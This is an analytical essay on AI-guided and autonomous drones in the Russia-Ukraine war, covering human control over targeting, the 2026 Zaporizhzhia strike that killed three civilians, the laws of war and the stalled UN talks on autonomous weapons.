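A person can control an AI-guided weapon by choosing each target, or by stopping an attack on a target the software has chosen. If nobody can do either, the weapon is fully autonomous. The table sorts some of the drones in this war by whether a person can do each of these things.

| Drone | Who chooses the particular target? | Can a person still stop the attack? |
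|---|---|---|
| FPV drone steered by radio or cable | Pilot | Yes, while the link lasts |
| Lupynis-10-TFL-1 after lock-on | Pilot | At most while the link lasts |
| Hornet with a working link | Software proposes, operator confirms | Yes, by refusing to confirm |
| Hornet without a link | Reportedly the software | No |
| Later V2Us and some Molniyas | Software | No |

With the Lupynis, a pilot can choose a target but may be unable to stop the attack. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers the last 500 metres in 18 seconds, and if jamming has cut the link, the pilot can't call it off when a bus pulls up beside the tank. Lock-on still leaves people with about as much control as many older weapons do. A gunner can't recall an artillery shell either, and shells often fly for longer than 18 seconds.

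The reverse arrangement, in which software attacks unless a person objects, has existed for decades on warships, whose automatic guns can fire at incoming missiles faster than a sailor could approve each shot. The Insider reports that Eric Schmidt expects combat AI in general to move this way, with people supervising broadly instead of controlling every shot. The arrangement is poorly suited to a front where radio links are jammed, because an operator needs a working link to veto an attack, and the same link would let them approve one. The main advantage of a veto is that one person can supervise more drones. If six drones find targets within the same minute, an operator who must approve each attack has ten seconds per decision.

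Even a fully autonomous drone carries out human decisions. Somebody chooses the area it searches, the types of object it may attack and the confidence score its software must reach before the drone dives. The choice of area can matter more than the quality of the software. Suppose a network recognises 90 per cent of military vehicles and misclassifies 5 per cent of civilian vehicles as military. On a supply road where 90 of every 100 vehicles are military, it would select about one civilian vehicle for every 160 military ones. On an ordinary road where only 10 in 100 are military, a third of the vehicles it selected would be civilian.

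Ukraine seems to have relied on the choice of area when it first used such a weapon. UNITED24 Media's August 2026 article *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* retells what drone engineer Alexander Kokhanovskyy told New Scientist. In his account, ten quadcopters flew towards Russian positions near Bakhmut in 2024 with no link to an operator. "Everything it sees will be killed," Kokhanovskyy said. Pilots then inspected the area with other drones and found that the ten had hit a couple of soldiers and a truck. Nobody else has publicly confirmed this. If it happened as he described, the attack was defensible only if the crew had good reason to think that no civilians were left in the area.

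### The Zaporizhzhia strike

On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, killing Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student; Oleksii Svirin, 41; and Roman Karpii, 48. The New York Times investigated the attack and reported in August that AI alone had guided its final part. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises the evidence, and The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) adds details of how the attack went wrong.

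According to the investigators, an operator had sent the drone towards that petrol station, and the software chose the exact point of attack as it got close. Its developers had reportedly trained it to recognise propane tanks. Yildirim (2026) writes in *Fully AI-Guided Russian Drones Have Reportedly Killed Ukrainian Civilians* that the drone failed to get round a building near the station and crashed into a wall before reaching the tanks.

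The evidence comes from Ukrainian drone experts, military officials and forensic investigators, who examined the wreckage of this drone and of other Molniyas that struck the city. The drones had cameras but no antennas. The one that killed the three people was flying in a group of about six, none of which transmitted a radio signal. The wreckage contained Nvidia Jetson Orin modules, small computers for robots and machine vision that cost a few hundred dollars. Ukrainian officials said that one module was not encrypted. It contained pictures of the terrain, which would help the drone stay on course, and code showing what kinds of target the software could recognise and attack.

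The missing antennas and the radio silence are good evidence that nobody was steering by radio. A drone steered through a fibre-optic cable emits no radio signal either, but investigators would expect to find its reel. But neither fact shows that the software chose a target, since a drone that flies to stored coordinates doesn't need an antenna either. The Nvidia module could have been there only for navigation. The case for autonomy therefore depends mostly on the code, which the public knows about only from statements by Ukrainian officials and experts. The newspaper's reporters photographed the modules in two other drones, and Nvidia confirmed what they were. The wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the article, and Russia has not acknowledged the incident.

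The investigators are still probably right. Before the strike, Ukraine had found similar wreckage with a camera and computer but no antenna, and it says Russia had been testing autonomous drones in Zaporizhzhia since May. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called this the first documented case of a Russian drone killing civilians while using an autonomous system. The V2U attack on vehicles and civilians in May 2025 could be an earlier case of civilian harm, but a person may have been directing those drones by modem.

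It is less clear that the AI's choice of target caused the deaths. A person decided to attack a petrol station in a city. The drone then exploded in the wrong place because it could not steer round a building, not because it mistook people for propane tanks. If the software had worked perfectly, the drone would have blown up the station's propane tanks, which might have killed more people.

A pilot watching live video might have avoided the building, or seen the people there and turned away. But human control does not protect civilians from a pilot who intends to harm them. In 2025 a UN commission of inquiry concluded that Russian drone pilots had deliberately attacked civilians around Kherson whom they could see on their screens.

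### Is human approval a real safeguard?

Ukrainian developers usually answer fears of killer robots by saying that a human selects the target. The head of The Fourth Law's test team told Kakissis the same and insisted that safeguards keep the company's drones from going rogue. The Fourth Law's founder, Yaroslav Azhnyuk, compared AI to fire and steel, which people have used for both good and bad.

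This answer works well for the Lupynis, whose pilot does pick the car, but less well for the technology in general. Azhnyuk himself says such software makes it possible to choose targets autonomously, and his company's road map leads to drones that search and attack without a pilot. He also said that his drones are no more likely to start a "Terminator uprising" than a warehouse of artillery shells. That is surely true, but the more realistic danger is that a drone following its instructions attacks the wrong truck.

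Andrew Hoskins, a professor at the University of Edinburgh who studies AI and war, doubts that human approval means much even where an army requires it. He told UNITED24 Media that the idea of a "human in the loop" is "a nonsensical argument", because operators are under almost constant pressure to defer to the speed and authority of AI. Everyone is happy when an operator correctly agrees with the software, but correctly disagreeing changes nothing. One could add that an operator who wrongly disagrees lets a target such as a Russian howitzer escape, so agreeing is the operator's safest choice.

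Hoskins describes a real pressure, but armies can measure its strength. In an exercise, they could mix wrecks and civilian vehicles into the software's proposals and count how many the operators reject. If operators approve nearly all of these false targets, Hoskins is right and the approval is a formality. Even a flawed check can be worth having. If the software proposes five wrong targets in every 100 and operators catch three, their review prevents 60 per cent of the errors. No published test of this kind seems to exist for any drone in the war.

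Ukraine's own rules are unclear. UNITED24 Media reports that the Defence Ministry prohibits fully autonomous operation and requires people to verify targets in the final stages of an interception, but also that Ukraine has no official policy or framework for autonomous weapons. These statements could both be true if the ministry has only internal instructions, or if its rule covers only interceptors. But according to Meduza, Fedorov has said that Ukraine's armed forces are testing AI systems in Crimea that select targets independently. Either those tests are an exception or the rule is narrower than it sounds. No deaths from the tests had been reported by late August.

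In *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones*, McAuliffe (2026) worries that battlefield incentives will "completely push aside human targeting". Jamming is the strongest of these incentives, and Shekhovtsov also considers it the main driver of drone development in this war. If an army required an operator to approve every strike, and jamming cut off half of its drones just before approval, it would lose half its strikes. Few commanders would accept that for long if the enemy had no such rule.

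Jamming has pushed armies towards fibre-optic cable as well as autonomy, and cable keeps a pilot in control until impact. The Azov officer's rule that only an operator decides on a strike shows that a unit can also choose to leave the decision to a person when its drone could attack without one. McAuliffe's "completely" therefore seems too strong for Ukraine so far. Her concern is most justified for long flights, where cable is too short or too expensive and the link is most likely to fail.

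### Fedorov's "new nuclear weapon"

After leaving office, Fedorov called autonomous weapons "the new nuclear weapon" and said that only they could provide the security the world needs, according to The Insider. He said that countries that have them will be protected.

The comparison with nuclear weapons is poor if it means deterrence through fear of destruction. Nuclear weapons deter because a single one can destroy a city and few countries have them. A drone that picks its own target can run on a computer costing a few hundred dollars, and Russia already has such drones. Russia and Ukraine have both kept fighting despite each other's drones.

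Fedorov's argument is stronger if he means that a small country could make an invasion hopeless. A large neighbour has less reason to attack if machines can hold the border and the defender never runs out of soldiers. Ukraine's experience partly supports this, because drones already help a few soldiers hold long stretches of front. But people still choose the targets for most of those drones, so the experience supports having many drones and only weakly supports removing the human decision.

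President Zelenskyy has made the same comparison for the opposite purpose. In a September 2025 speech to the UN General Assembly, he said global rules on AI in weapons were as urgent as preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, according to UNN's *Global rules on AI use in various types of weapons are needed*. BreakingNews.ie's *Ukraine's Zelensky says world is in most destructive arms race in history* quotes his prediction that drones would soon be attacking people "all by themselves". He pointed to North Korea's test of a tactical drone as a sign that even countries with limited resources can build dangerous weapons. This is also a good reply to Fedorov, because a country can't rely for long on the protection of a weapon that almost anyone can make.

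A year later, Zelenskyy told the General Assembly that by 2027 there could be a real likelihood that AI, and not only people, would make decisions on the battlefield, Korrespondent.net reported. According to RBC-Ukraine, he said the war had to end before that happened. AI had apparently already chosen a target in Zaporizhzhia that July, so he presumably meant a time when such decisions become common. He also had a reason to stress the danger, since he was asking other countries to help end the war.

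Zelenskyy's government is meanwhile helping companies train models for drones that find their own targets. A country can want a rule that binds both sides and still prepare for not getting one, but each side's preparations give the other a reason to speed up its own.

### Must a country under attack justify its weapons?

The state-backed UNITED24 Media asks whether existence will always come before ethics in a war for survival. Hoskins is sympathetic despite his doubts about human approval. He said that a country facing an existential threat "will use whatever means possible" and that international law will always clash with that to some extent. The Strategist's *The autonomous arms race in the Russia–Ukraine war* (2026) describes Ukraine as using asymmetric means to defend itself, preserve its soldiers' lives and raise the costs for Russia. Those are strong reasons to use AI, since a drone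 that finishes its own attack may save a crew from launching three more under fire.

Ukraine still has to explain how it protects civilians. The laws of war apply equally to the attacker and the country it attacks, because civilians need the same protection whichever side is in the right. Ukraine's right to defend itself does not make every method of fighting lawful.

Ukraine also has a practical reason for restraint. Its AI-guided drones search for trucks on roads through occupied Ukraine, where many civilian drivers are Ukrainian citizens. If a Hornet without a link mistakes a delivery van for an army truck, it may kill someone Ukraine is fighting to liberate, a problem Russia doesn't face when it sends drones to Zaporizhzhia.

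### International law and the Geneva decision

Existing law covers much of this. Armies must distinguish civilians from soldiers and civilian objects from military ones. They must not attack if they expect civilian harm to be excessive compared with the military advantage. They must also take feasible precautions, including cancelling an attack if they learn that the target is civilian. These duties apply to every weapon and bind people and states, so a commander can't transfer them to software.

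A fully autonomous drone makes the duty to cancel an attack hard to meet, because nobody is watching. Its users have to take most of their precautions before launch, by choosing the area, the time and the types of target carefully. Sending such a drone along a military road with no civilians could be lawful, but using one to look for propane tanks in a city is much harder to justify. A petrol station can be a military target if it supplies an army, but the attacker would still have to consider the people filling up their cars.

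Yildirim argues that AI systems are so opaque that it is hard to say who is responsible when something goes badly wrong. This objection is serious when a network makes a mistake nobody could have foreseen, but less so in Zaporizhzhia, where people chose the petrol station and approved the use of an experimental weapon in a city. They are responsible for those decisions whatever the software did afterwards.

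Amnesty International and Access Now, a digital rights group, go further in a joint statement that Yildirim quotes. They argue that the speed and scale of AI targeting, along with unreliable data, may make it impossible to respect the laws of war sufficiently, and their concern is not limited to malfunctions. Their argument is about large language models that generate and rank targets, so it applies less well to a small network that recognises propane tanks than to command systems that suggest targets faster than officers can examine them.

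No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, and countries have not agreed on what "autonomous" means. Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross, told UNITED24 Media that clarity is plainly needed. Governments have discussed the subject for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement.

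Before UN talks in Geneva in November 2026, Brazil, Austria, Mexico and four other countries proposed opening negotiations on rules for AI-guided weapons, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). About 100 countries wanted the rules to be legally binding, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, as The News International's *'Killer robots'* (2026) reports. Some formal meetings were cancelled because Russia objected to the rules of procedure. The talks ended on 21 November with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. It is still undecided whether the accord will be binding.

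The meeting's Swiss chair, Julien Thoeni, called this a significant achievement, given how divided the world is. A diplomat from a country that wants new laws called it "disappointing but could have been much worse", according to a Reuters report in The News International. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots complained of a "watered-down mandate". The critics are right about the timing. Russia took only a few months to remove the modems from its V2U drones. By 2028, countries may be trying to restrict weapons that their armies already depend on.

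Some observers want to negotiate outside the convention, where no single country could block a text. Supporters of bans on landmines and cluster munitions secured treaties this way, but Russia and the United States never joined either one. Ukraine joined the landmine ban, then moved to leave it in 2025 because it was fighting Russia, which the ban did not bind. If Ukraine joined a treaty on autonomous weapons without Russia, it would again be bound by rules that did not apply to its enemy.

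A treaty would also be hard to enforce. Nvidia says it does not sell the Jetson Orin in Russia but can't track modules after resellers buy them. Ukraine's military intelligence reported finding one made in March 2025 in a new Russian cruise missile, according to The Insider. A treaty could not ban an ordinary commercial computer, and inspectors could not determine from a drone's hardware whether it waits for approval to attack, since a software update can change that overnight. A rule that every such weapon must record who approved its target might be easier to enforce, at least when investigators recover the computer intact.
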